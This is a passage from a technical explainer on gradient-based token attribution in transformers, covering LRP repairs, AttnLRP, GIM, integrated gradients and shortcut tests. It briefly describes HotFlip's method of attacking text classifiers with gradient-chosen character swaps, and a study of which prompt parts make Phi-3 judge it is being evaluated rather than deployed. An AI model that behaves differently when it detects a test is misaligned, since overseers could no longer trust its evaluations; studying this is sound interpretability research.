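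sum of input scores = sum of output scores + 2 × (sum over j of Cov_j(q_j, x) · ∂s/∂y_j)

Here q_j stands for the matching scores from position j to the other positions, before softmax, and Cov_j is their covariance with the vectors x, using the attention weights as probabilities. The covariance is there because scaling up the input also makes the attention weights more uneven. The factor of 2 comes from the query and the key, which each cause this effect once. (Ali and colleagues assume that the inputs have a weighted mean of zero, but the formula holds without that assumption.)

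An example with single numbers instead of vectors shows the size of the error. A receiving token with the value 1 attends to two source tokens, A with the value 1 and B with the value 0. Each matching score is 1.10 times the product of the receiving token and the source token, so the scores are 1.10 for A and 0 for B. Softmax turns these into weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and the output is 0.75. The attention-weighted covariance between the scores and the source values is 0.206. Gradient-times-input gives 0.96 to A, 0 to B and 0.21 to the receiving token, which adds up to 1.16 instead of 0.75.

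### Holding parts of the model constant

Ali and colleagues' remedy is to let the model run normally but calculate the gradient as if the troublesome parts were fixed numbers:

1. Run the model on the text. All its outputs stay the same as before.
2. In every normalisation layer, keep the number the layer divided by and treat it as a constant.
3. In every attention head, treat the attention weights as constants as well.
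4. Run the backward pass from the target score, multiply each token's resulting gradient by its embedding, and add up the products.

In PyTorch, steps 2 and 3 each take one call to `detach`, which stops the gradient from flowing through a value. The backward pass then has less to compute, so the method took 0.012 seconds per sentence in their tests, compared with 0.017 for the ordinary version.

In the one-token example with the embedding (3, 4), holding the divisor constant at 5 gives a gradient of (0, 2) and a gradient-times-input score of 8, which equals the target score. In the one-token decoder, the same change turns −0.35 into 0.71, which is also correct. However, the repaired gradient is unsuitable for a gradient-L2 map because its length can differ from the real sensitivity. In the first example, its length is 2, while the real sensitivity is 1.2.

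The idea comes from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues designed in 2015 to find how much each pixel contributes to an image classifier's output. LRP starts with the output score, called relevance, and distributes it backward through the layers, keeping the total constant. In a linear layer, each input receives relevance in proportion to its contribution to the output. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted LRP to transformers but stopped at the attention heads, because its purpose was to identify which heads mattered. In linear layers, the LRP rule is the same as gradient-times-input, so Ali and colleagues could fix gradient-times-input by changing only the layers that don't preserve the total.

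Ali and colleagues tested the repair on a sentiment classifier for film reviews and on a graph-based model for handwritten digits. With the repair, the token or image scores added up to roughly the output. Small discrepancies remained, probably because constant terms in the linear layers don't belong to any input. The ordinary scores added up to values much further from the output, and on digits their sum tended to fall as the output rose. Competition in the residual stream could produce this pattern, but they did not test for that.

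Adding up is only useful if it also makes the map better at finding the important words. To check this, Ali and colleagues began with a text of "unknown" tokens, restored the real words from the highest-scoring down, and tracked the probability of the correct label. A higher average probability means that the map put the useful words first. These are the means over their seven text datasets:

| Ranking | Average probability of the correct label |
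|---|---|
| Random | 0.55 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.71 |
| Attention weights held constant | 0.72 |
| Normalisation held constant | 0.76 |
| Both held constant | 0.77 |

The repair improved the result on all seven classifiers, and most of the gain came from its change to normalisation. These were small models from 2022 (the film-review one was right 81.3% of the time), so the size of the gain is weak evidence about newer models. Gradient-times-input also did far better than chance, which would be surprising if its scores were nearly zero, as in the BERT derivation. Ali and colleagues measured it on the "positionally encoded embedding vectors present in the first layer", which may mean after the first normalisation.

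### Giving attention its share

Holding the attention weights constant leaves out the receiving token's effect on them. In the example with A and B, the repaired scores are 0.75 for A and zero for B and the receiving token, which correctly add up to the output. But if the receiving token were zero, A and B would get equal weights and the output would fall to 0.5.

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, proposed rules that pass some relevance back through the attention weights. When two numbers are multiplied, each gets half of the product's relevance. This is the correction for k = 2, and in Edin and colleagues' example it turns 360 into the correct 180. AttnLRP uses ordinary gradient-times-input for softmax and still treats the divisor in normalisation as a constant.

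The softmax rule does not preserve the total, and Achtibat and colleagues argue that it shouldn't. With N inputs of zero, softmax still gives each position a weight of 1/N, so part of its output is a kind of built-in constant that no token produced. Here are the three methods on the attention example, next to the real effect of setting each token to zero:

| | A | B | Receiving token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
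| Gradient-times-input | 0.96 | 0 | 0.21 | 1.16 |
| Attention weights held constant | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.43 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| Effect of setting the token to zero | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

None of them matches the last row, and that row doesn't sum to the output of 0.75. Ordinary gradient-times-input is closest for the receiving token. Its larger failures come from normalisation, which this example leaves out.

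Activation functions can also keep contributions from adding up. Many newer models use SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1. At an input of 2, its output is 1.76 but its slope is 1.09, so gradient times input gives 2.18. LXT's *How does the Input*Gradient Framework work?* fixes this by replacing the slope in the backward pass with the output divided by the input. Here that ratio is 0.88, so the result is 0.88 × 2 = 1.76, which equals the output.

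Early software for these methods calculated relevance explicitly at every layer. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, proved that all the rules in LRP and AttnLRP for transformers are equivalent to gradient-times-input with a modified backward pass, so the explicit calculation is unnecessary. To halve the relevance at a product, for example, the code splits the product into two equal parts and detaches one, which halves the gradient without changing the output. On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, AttnLRP ran about 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast with this method as with the older software.

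Arras and colleagues also compared the methods on more than 28,000 Wikipedia sentences in which a model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb. At least one noun of the opposite number stands between the subject and the verb as a distraction. The target was contrastive, with the other verb form as the foil. The figures show how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens:

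| Model | Random | Gradient norm (L1 or squared L2) | Gradient-times-input | LRP, attention weights constant | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| BERT large | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.89 |

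Ordinary gradient-times-input scored close to chance on GPT-2 and not much better on Llama. Both repairs more than doubled its score on GPT-2 small and XL, and AttnLRP did so on every model. AttnLRP scored higher than the other repair on BERT and Llama but lower on GPT-2. Another method, ALTI-Logit, which also holds attention weights and normalisation constant, scored higher than both repairs on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the model families differ. The test also assumes that a model choosing the right verb relied on the subject, which is likely but not certain.

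*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares attribution maps with the change in BERT's output when one token at a time is removed from film reviews. Maps computed with attention weights held constant tracked these changes better than AttnLRP's did, mainly because of the middle and late layers. In the earlier layers, passing relevance through the attention weights could help.

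You et al. also found a logical weakness in the half-and-half rule, which is that its scores depend on the order of multiplication even when the function and its gradients are the same. For the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, if the model multiplies the first two numbers first, they score 6 each and the third scores 12. If it multiplies the last two first, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. Setting any one of the numbers to zero removes all 24, and ordinary gradient-times-input correctly scores each number 24, so its scores sum to 72 (k is 3). The half-and-half scores sum to the correct total of 24, but they no longer match the effect of setting each number to zero.

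### When two tokens carry the same information

Even a backward pass that includes attention can miss its influence. Edin and colleagues describe a head that gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions with the values 1, 1 and 0. Suppressing the first position has no effect, because softmax moves its weight to the second, which has the same value. The same is true the other way round. Only suppressing both changes the output. They call this attention self-repair, and show why the gradient misses it:

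∂s/∂a_j = w_j × (sum over k of w_k (h_j − h_k))

In this formula, a_j is the matching score for position j, w_j is its attention weight, and h_j is the slope of the target score with respect to that weight. If every position with substantial weight has the same slope h, the differences are zero and the gradient almost disappears. Edin and colleagues found between 65 and 1,200 such cases per input on average, depending on the model and dataset.

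Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) makes three changes to the backward pass. It holds the normalisation divisors constant, halves the gradient at products (including those in gated layers), and recalculates softmax with all the matching scores divided by 2. The last change evens out the weights, so positions with different values count for more and the differences no longer cancel. With matching scores of 10, 10 and 0 in the example above, this makes the first position's gradient roughly a hundred times as large. GIM then multiplies the modified gradient by the token's embedding minus the embedding of a space, so its baseline is a space rather than zero.

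Edin and colleagues tested GIM on seven language models and six classification datasets, covering sentiment, hate speech, fact checking and yes-or-no questions. They replaced the highest-scoring tokens with spaces, one after another, and measured the average fall in the model's output as a fraction of its original value. A larger fall is better. Averaged over the six datasets, the results are:

| Model | Gradient-times-input | AttnLRP | GIM |
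|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.14 | not available | 0.56 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.08 | not available | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Repairing the backward pass clearly matters more than the choice of repair. GIM's small lead over AttnLRP is weak evidence that GIM is better, because the test replaces tokens with a space, which is also GIM's baseline, and Edin and colleagues picked the softmax setting using two of the six datasets. The models tested are also fairly small, date from 2024, and are well behind the best open models today.

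Removing one change at a time suggests which parts of GIM matter most. On Gemma-2 2B, the average fell from 0.56 to 0.44 without the constant divisors and to 0.21 without the halving, but only to 0.54 with ordinary softmax gradients. The pattern was similar on Llama-3.2 1B, except that the divisors mattered most. On Qwen-2.5 3B, however, the average rose from 0.69 to 0.77 without the constant divisors. A second test, which replaced the lowest-scoring tokens first, still gave better results with the divisors.

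Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the method is rough. Halving is correct only if the token fully affects both factors of a product, but it may affect one much more than the other. The softmax change assumes that removing a token would disturb all the interacting attention scores together, but whether it would depends on the token and the text.

### What the repaired score measures

Holding the attention weights and divisors constant, and treating the activation functions as LXT describes, turns the model into a linear function that gives the same output at this one input. The repaired score is exactly how much a token contributes to the target score in that linear function, given the attention weights and divisors that the whole text produced.

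Suppose a prompt lists people and their room numbers and ends with the question "Which room is Ana in?", and the model answers "12". An attention head may use the name in the question to find the right line and copy the number from it. A map with constant attention weights credits the "12" in the list for the copying but gives the name in the question no credit for directing the head there, although replacing "Ana" with "Ben" would change the answer. The name can still get a score through other routes if the model copies information about it forward. AttnLRP and GIM also give the name some credit for directing attention, but the amount depends on their rules for splitting products and handling softmax.

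The model's constant terms also receive part of the total. Arras and colleagues point out that LRP scores add up exactly to the logit only if all these terms are zero, and suggest setting them to zero to test the code. If the scores still don't add up to the logit, the code has a bug. The test works for the version of LRP that holds attention weights fixed, but not for AttnLRP, whose softmax rule loses part of the total by design.

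Position vectors also receive part of the total. In the first example, with the divisor held constant, the word vector (3, 1) scores 2 and the position vector (0, 3) scores 6. A map that shows only the word's score leaves out three quarters of the total, and one that shows the sum of 8 credits the word with its position's effect. *Revisiting LRP* argues that existing LRP methods for transformers ignore position, so their scores fail to add up to the total and they miss a distinct kind of relevance.

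The repaired score still estimates contribution, but researchers sometimes use it to measure sensitivity. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies AttnLRP's modified gradient to forecasting models, averages the absolute scores over many inputs, and uses the result as a stand-in for the average squared slope, a measure of sensitivity. The two would rank the inputs identically in a linear model whose inputs all vary on the same scale, but they may not for token embeddings.

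## When a small change says little about a real one

Both heatmaps use the slope of the target score at the original text. Most people who read them want to know what the model would have answered if a word were removed or replaced, which is a larger change than the slope describes. Repairing the backward pass doesn't solve this problem, because the repaired model is still a linear approximation at a single input. Whether the slope predicts the effect of a deletion depends on how the target score changes as the input moves from the original text to the edited one. Functions of one or two variables are enough to show how this prediction can fail.

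### Flat, redundant and curved functions

Suppose a token supplies evidence x = 2, and the target score is s = min(1, x), which rises with x but never goes above 1. The function is flat at x = 2, so the slope is 0, and so are the gradient-times-input and gradient-L2 scores. Yet setting x to 0 lowers s from 1 to 0. This is called saturation, and a softmax probability close to 1 is a common source of it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses the same function to argue against plain gradients. The gradient-L2 score of 0 is correct as a measure of sensitivity, because x would have to fall by more than 1 before s changed, but it doesn't mean that the token is unimportant.

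A saturated token and an irrelevant one both score zero. In this example, deleting the token and running the model again would show which it is. That test is fairly simple, although the Learning Interpretability Tool tutorial warns that there is no simple way to tell the two apart.

Removing one token at a time can miss their effect if two tokens carry the same information. Let s = min(1, x_1 + x_2), with both inputs equal to 1. The sum is 2, and s is flat once the sum exceeds 1, so both slopes are zero. Removing either token lowers the sum to 1 but leaves s at 1, consistent with the zero scores. Removing both lowers s to 0. "Mediocre" and "bad" in the earlier film review may work like this, and attention self-repair produces the same pattern inside a model.

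Ancona and colleagues found signs of redundancy in a network that reads handwritten digits. On an image of a zero, integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty middle of the digit, while blanking out one pixel at a time gave that area low scores. They then removed pixels one after another in the order each map ranked them. Following the one-at-a-time map changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, following the integrated-gradients map had the larger effect. They explain this by suggesting that many central pixels matter together even though none matters much alone.

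Redundancy also limits how far a ranking can carry over from one model to another. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no complete ranking of correlated inputs can be both faithful and stable, assuming only that equally good models can rely on different inputs. A map of one particular model can still be correct, but a retrained model with the same accuracy might rely on "bad" where the old one relied on "mediocre".

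Curvature causes a different error, in which the slope is nonzero but the wrong size. If s = x² and x = 3, the slope is 6 and the gradient-times-input score is 18, but setting x to zero lowers s by only 9. This is the same double counting that occurs with queries and keys. A curve that bends the other way makes the estimate too small. If s = √x and x = 9, the score is 1.5, but setting x to zero lowers s by 3. In both cases, the slope gives a good estimate for small steps. For example, increasing x from 3 to 3.1 raises x² by 0.61, close to the 0.6 estimated from the slope.

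Adding the second derivative corrects the estimate for x² exactly, since 18 − ½ × 2 × 3² = 9. This takes a lot of computation in a transformer, where a prompt of 2,000 tokens with 768 coordinates each has more than two trillion second derivatives. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) uses random vectors to estimate only the overall size of each token's second derivatives, and combines this with attention weights and the measured effect of masking the token. The method needs masking because second derivatives can't be used to detect saturation. For example, the slope and second derivative of min(1, x) are both zero at x = 2.

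How well a small change predicts the effect of a real one depends on the model. Ancona and colleagues also tested a very shallow network that judged film reviews. The network behaved almost linearly, so all their methods agreed, and the scores predicted the effect of removing almost any number of words. A developer can't assume that a large transformer will behave the same way.

### Words change in jumps

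An embedding can move by any amount in a calculation, but a text can't change that way. A token can only give way to another token, whose embedding usually lies some distance off, and the points in between correspond to no text at all. The useful step is therefore the one from the current embedding x_i to the embedding e_v of some replacement v:

change in s ≈ g_i · (e_v − x_i)

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used this estimate to attack text classifiers. They estimated the change in the loss, which an attacker wants to raise, and mostly swapped single characters. Like Denil and colleagues, they wrote each input as a vector with a single 1. They subtracted the slope for the old character from the slope for the new one, which gives the formula above. One forward and one backward pass give the estimate for every possible swap at every position. Measuring every swap directly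 would take about 600,000 runs for a 20-token sentence with a vocabulary of 30,000.

In one news item, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the classifier's prediction from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95% confidence. When allowed to change up to 10% of the characters, the attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the texts. This shows that the estimate is good enough to find some damaging swaps, which is easier than accurately estimating the effect of every swap. Ebrahimi and colleagues also recomputed the gradient after each swap in the attack instead of using one gradient for several edits.

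Their examples also show that a tiny edit to the text can greatly change the model's internal representation of it. Changing "local" to "loral" moved the word's internal vector so far that its nearest neighbour became "moral". Attacks that replace whole words are harder if they must preserve the meaning. When Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only replacements with similar embeddings and the same part of speech, they fooled a sentiment classifier on just 2% of the sentences it had labelled correctly. One successful attack replaced "good" with "terrific" in a scathing review.

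*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, treats the same estimate as a form of explanation, and multiplying it out shows how it relates to the two heatmaps:

g_i · (e_v − x_i) = g_i · e_v − g_i · x_i

The last term is the gradient-times-input score, which is the same for every replacement. If e_v were the zero vector, only that term would remain, so gradient-times-input estimates the effect of swapping in a token that no vocabulary contains. The swap estimate also avoids the weakness that Kindermans and colleagues used to make a cat appear in a heatmap. Adding the same vector to every embedding changes e_v and x_i equally, so it cancels in the difference.

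By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the estimated effect of a swap is at most the gradient-L2 score times the distance between the two embeddings. A swap reaches this limit only if it moves the embedding parallel to the gradient, and the vocabulary may contain no word that does this. In the three-token linear model, token 1 has embedding (2, 0) and gradient (0, 3), so it scores 3 for gradient-L2 and 0 for gradient-times-input. Replacing it with a copy of token 2 would raise s by 3, and with a copy of token 3, by 6. But if every embedding had a second coordinate of zero, no replacement for token 1 would change s, and its gradient-L2 score would still be 3.

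Saturation and curvature also affect the swap estimate, because it too extrapolates linearly over a large change. The estimate is most useful for choosing which swaps to test. A developer who wants to know whether a name matters can rank a few hundred other names by the estimate, then run the model with the top ten and a few from further down the list.

### Averaging the slope along a path

Integrated gradients, the method Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, replaces the slope at one point with the average slope on the way from a baseline to the input. Write b for the baseline, with one vector b_i per token. The path runs in a straight line from b to x, and α measures how far along it the calculation has got:

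IG_i = (x_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ g_i(b + α(x − b)) dα

Here g_i(…) is token i's gradient at that point of the path. All the tokens move together. The scores then satisfy completeness for any model with reasonably well-behaved gradients:

IG_1 + IG_2 + … + IG_n = s(x) − s(b)

This follows from the chain rule. A small step along the path changes s by the sum of each token's gradient times its movement, and these changes add up to the total change from s(b) to s(x).

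In the redundancy example with a baseline of zero, the path passes through the points (α, α), where x_1 + x_2 is 2α. Both slopes are 1 for the first half of the path, where the sum is below 1, and 0 for the second half. The average slope is 0.5, so each token scores 0.5, and the scores add up to 1, which is the effect of removing both tokens.

| Function and input | Gradient-times-input | Integrated gradients from zero | Drop when one input goes to zero | Drop when all do |
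|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, x) at 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| min(1, x_1 + x_2) at (1, 1) | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| x² at 3 | 18 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| min(x_1, x_2) at (1, 3) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |

Integrated gradients scores add up to the total change in s between the baseline and the input, but a single token's score may not equal the drop in s from removing that token. The two scores of 0.5 would be the same for s = (x_1 + x_2) / 2, where removing one token does lower s by 0.5. So the map can't distinguish two tokens where either one is enough without the other from two that each contribute half of s.

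In the last row, from Sundararajan and colleagues, both inputs are necessary, but the second gets an attribution of zero because it is never the smaller of the two along the path. They compare this with the Shapley–Shubik method, which adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order, averages the effects and gives each input 0.5. They call the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective. A developer deciding whether to delete the second token might disagree, because deleting it would reduce the model's score to zero.

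Software replaces the integral with an average over m steps. For x² at 3, the usual formula gives 9 × (1 + 1/m). One step gives 18, the same as gradient-times-input, while 20 steps give 9.45 and 100 steps give 9.09. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5%, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. They advise checking the scores' sum against s(x) − s(b) and adding steps if the two differ. The check is worth doing, but it catches only errors in the arithmetic, not a bad baseline.

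Sundararajan and colleagues also argued from axioms that the straight path is the natural one, and that integrated gradients is the only path method that treats interchangeable inputs alike. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) then gave four new sets of axioms, each of which uniquely identifies the method. This repairs the theory, but someone who wants to know what happens when a word is removed has no particular reason to accept the axioms.

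### What stands for a missing word

The score depends on which baseline the text is compared with. For min(1, x) at x = 2, a baseline of 0 gives a score of 1, a baseline of 1 gives 0, and a baseline of −1 gives 2. A black image is a plausible baseline for images because it shows nothing, but text has no obvious equivalent.

A zero-vector baseline represents a missing word as an embedding of length zero. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that this is not a valid input, but they defend it because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, which makes zero the limiting case of an unimportant word. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) reports that integrated gradients showed no discernible pattern on a question-answering example, and speculates that the zero baseline was the cause.

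Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, examined gradients along the integrated-gradients path in Llama 3.2. In their example, the gradient-L2 map for the predicted word "liberal" highlighted "Columbia", but integrated gradients put most of the colour on the earliest tokens. When the embeddings were at about 1% of their full length, the gradients were large and fell off roughly exponentially after the first positions. They attribute this to attention sinks, the tendency of many transformers to attend heavily to the first few tokens whatever they are. Further along the path, words such as "and" often had the top scores.

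Normalisation probably makes this worse. A normalisation layer divides a vector by its own size, so its gradients grow as the vector shrinks, until the small constant ε dominates the divisor. However, the evidence is a single worked example that used the length of each token's integrated-gradients vector instead of the sum of its coordinates, so terms that normally cancel did not. In the paper's own removal tests, integrated gradients was the best of the established methods in four of twelve settings, and it took about 20 times as much computation as a single gradient.

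Padding is filler that makes all the texts in a batch the same length, and *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) describes it as the usual baseline for text. Models normally ignore padded positions, so this baseline represents a missing word with a token that the model never has to interpret. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) objects that the padding embedding is untrained and could happen to lie close to some words and far from others. A word close to it would get a low score just because of that closeness.

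A mask token, as in BERT, has the advantage that the model has been trained to handle it. During training, masks replaced random words and BERT had to predict them. But a mask indicates that some word belongs in that position, so masking a word is different from deleting it. If "not" is masked in "The film was not good", the model may fill the gap with "very" or with "not" itself, whereas deleting "not" leaves the positive sentence "The film was good".

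*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) compared masks and padding as baselines by checking whether the output at the baseline was near zero, as Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. For texts of 100 tokens, the output was 0.07 with all masks and 1.12 with all padding. For a single token, the two were almost equal, at 1.36 and 1.40. The test makes most sense if the target is a difference of two logits, where zero means no preference, because a single logit has no such natural zero.

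Most models that write text have no mask token, so zero baselines are still used for them. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) examines which parts of a prompt lead Phi-3, a family of small models from Microsoft, to judge that it is facing a test rather than a real user. It attributes the logit of "Evaluation" minus the logit of "Deployment" along a 50-step path from an all-zero baseline. The scores for the surrounding instructions are then set to zero so that the heatmap colours only the text under study, which means the visible scores no longer add up to the change in the target. Keeping the instructions at full strength along the whole path would fix this, and the scores would then add up to the effect of the text given the instructions. Sundararajan and colleagues did something similar for translation by leaving the start and end markers of the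 sentence in the baseline.

Averaging over several baselines makes the result depend less on any one of them. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) tested image attribution methods that follow curved paths through realistic pictures. The curved paths gave no consistent benefit, and averaging over straight paths from many random-noise baselines did best overall. Adding noise to embeddings doesn't produce text, so the finding may not carry over to language models. The closest equivalent would be to average over real words drawn at random, which would at least keep the baseline inside the vocabulary.

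### What completeness cannot guarantee

Even with a good baseline, scores that sum to the change in output may not show how the model behaves near the actual input. Suppose two models each have a single input, x = 2, and a baseline of zero. Up to x = 1.5, model A follows s = x/3 and model B follows s = x. Beyond that, A follows s = x − 1 and B follows s = 3 − x. Both give s = 0 at the baseline and s = 1 at x = 2, so completeness forces both scores to be 1. The plain gradient distinguishes the models because at x = 2 it is 1 for A and −1 for B, so a slight increase in x raises s in A and lowers it in B.

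*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) turns this kind of construction into a theorem about every attribution method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the score it would get from its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, both qualify. Suppose a user has only the scores and wants to decide between two hypotheses about how the output responds when one input moves within a certain range. No decision rule is guaranteed to beat a coin toss. Its worst-case rates of correctly accepting each hypothesis add up to at most one, and a user can do as well by ignoring the scores.

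The theorem requires a baseline outside the range of changes in question, as zero usually is. It also requires a set of possible models rich enough to combine any given behavior inside that range with almost any simple shape outside it. ReLU networks meet this second condition. Bilodeau and colleagues prove the result for continuous inputs and say that the same argument works for discrete inputs with more than a few possible values.

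"Impossible" means that no guarantee covers every model in that set. A trained language model is not an arbitrary member of the set, and its scores may well be informative. To see whether training helps, Bilodeau and colleagues tested networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, but no text. They checked whether attribution methods could tell if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the input at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance in almost every test. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images.

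The theorem also doesn't rule out using attribution scores to answer questions about the baseline itself. The scores for models A and B correctly show that both outputs fall by exactly 1 when x goes to zero. But integrated gradients should not replace gradient-L2 heatmaps as a measure of sensitivity to small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for small enough changes, the plain gradient can always distinguish a model that is sensitive to an input from one that is not. Complete and linear methods have no such guarantee, even for these small changes.

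For larger changes, they recommend running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and we want to detect an output change of more than 1% when one input moves by up to 5%. Their formula gives a 92% chance of detecting it with five random tries. For ten inputs that may have to move together, they estimate roughly 20,000 runs, so the method is much more practical for checking one suspicious word than for checking all combinations of ten.

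### The change that people have in mind

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (August 2026), Madsen, Ismail and colleagues argue that gradients measure the effect of infinitesimal changes, while people usually care about the effect of removing a feature or changing it substantially. This mismatch is part of their general case against explaining models after training. A gradient predicts the effect of a large change only if the model is close to linear over the whole change. Ordinary training doesn't encourage that, and the user may be unable to tell whether it holds.

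They define faithfulness relative to a stated set of changes and a tolerance. An explanation has to meet two conditions:

- Agreement: the scores predict the observed effect of each change to within the tolerance.
- Validity: the changes are of a kind that the model met in training, so that its response is not just extrapolation.

This definition is useful because it requires anyone who calls a map faithful to say what it is faithful to. If the change is setting x to zero, gradient-times-input is off by 1 in the saturation example and by 9 in the curvature example, and it is exact in the linear three-token model. Gradient-L2 doesn't predict the effect of removal, so it can't fail that test. For a tiny step in the steepest direction, it meets the agreement condition but fails the validity condition, because a slightly shifted embedding is not a token and never appears in ordinary training.

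Madsen and colleagues' objection holds against anyone who reads a gradient map as a list of what would happen if words were removed, but it has less force against a reader who wants to know about sensitivity. They are also too pessimistic about what a user can find out. Checking whether the map matches the actual effect of changing one token takes one extra run, and a dozen such runs would show whether the model is close to linear for the changes that matter on that prompt.

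Their own remedy is to train the model so that its attributions are valid. Their language model, Steerling-8B, is trained to fill in masked tokens, so masks are common in its training inputs. They then compute integrated gradients from the mask to the actual token, along what they describe as "a path of states the model was trained on". That description is true only of the two ends of the path. A token in training is either masked or not, so training never includes a blend such as 40% mask and 60% "cheese".

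A trained baseline doesn't guarantee that path attributions match the effect of masking, either. Madsen and colleagues define a token's attribution as the drop in the logit when a mask replaces that token alone. If all the tokens change together along the path, two redundant tokens get 0.5 each, as before, although masking either one changes nothing. If only one token changes and the others stay fixed, the result equals the drop exactly, but a single extra run with that token masked gives the same number without any gradients.

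## Which heatmap finds the tokens a model relies on

Invented functions show how each score can go wrong, but measuring how often this happens in a trained model takes an experiment with some independent evidence of which tokens the model used. Researchers have planted tokens that give away the answer in training data, compared heatmaps with the words that people marked as important, and removed the top-ranked tokens to see how much the output changed. These tests measure different things, and which method performs best often depends on the test.

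### Planted shortcuts

In 2021, Bastings and colleagues tested whether heatmaps can reveal shortcuts, which are rules that a model picks up from its training data but that fail on slightly different texts. Real classifiers learn such rules. For example, some sentiment classifiers largely ignore a film review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". Bastings and colleagues inserted made-up tokens into copies of real texts and set the label by one of three rules:

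- Single token: "#0" means label 0, and "#1" means label 1.
- Token in context: "#0" or "#1" decides the label, but only if another special token is also present.
- Ordered pair: the text contains both "#0" and "#1", and whichever comes first decides the label.

They applied each rule to short sentences from film reviews, to full reviews about ten times as long, and to Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. The planted texts made each training set 20% larger. For the two-token rules, they also put one special token into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that the token alone would not reveal it. They then trained BERT and an LSTM (a recurrent network) on every combination of dataset and rule.

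Before scoring any heatmaps, they checked that the models had learned the rules. On new texts whose labels all followed the rule, every model was right at least 99.7% of the time. Models of the same design trained only on the original data were right 50% of the time on these texts, which is chance level, so only the planted tokens indicated the label.

The main measure was precision, the share of planted tokens that appeared at the top of the heatmap's ranking. Only the top token counted for the single-token rule, and the top two counted for the other rules.

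| Texts and rule | BERT, gradient-L2 | BERT, gradient-times-input | LSTM, gradient-L2 | LSTM, gradient-times-input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reviews, single token | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Short reviews, token in context | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Short reviews, ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| Long reviews, single token | 0.99 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Long reviews, token in context | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
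| Long reviews, ordered pair | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Comments, single token | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Comments, token in context | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Comments, ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.88 |

For BERT, gradient-L2 found nearly all the planted tokens, while gradient-times-input missed more than half of them. For the LSTM, gradient-times-input did better in seven of the nine settings and found every single-token shortcut. Gradient-L2 had a precision of about 0.5 on all the two-token rules, as it would if it always found one token and missed the other. On comments with the token-in-context rule, finding both tokens meant going 26 tokens down the LSTM's gradient-L2 ranking on average. For single tokens in comments, gradient-L2 had a precision of 0.37, but the planted token ranked second on average.

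How each gradient was reduced to one number mattered just as much. For BERT, the L1 norm did as well as the L2 norm, but taking the mean of the gradient's components lowered precision to between 0.34 and 0.46. Another group had used the mean and found single-token shortcuts in the short reviews only 12–13% of the time. Bastings and colleagues blame that low rate on the use of the mean.

They suggest that gradient-L2 does better on BERT because BERT's residual connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer unchanged, make the gradients less noisy. That wouldn't explain why gradient-times-input does so much worse on BERT than on the LSTM. A more likely reason is the normalisation at BERT's input, which can bring the dot product close to zero.

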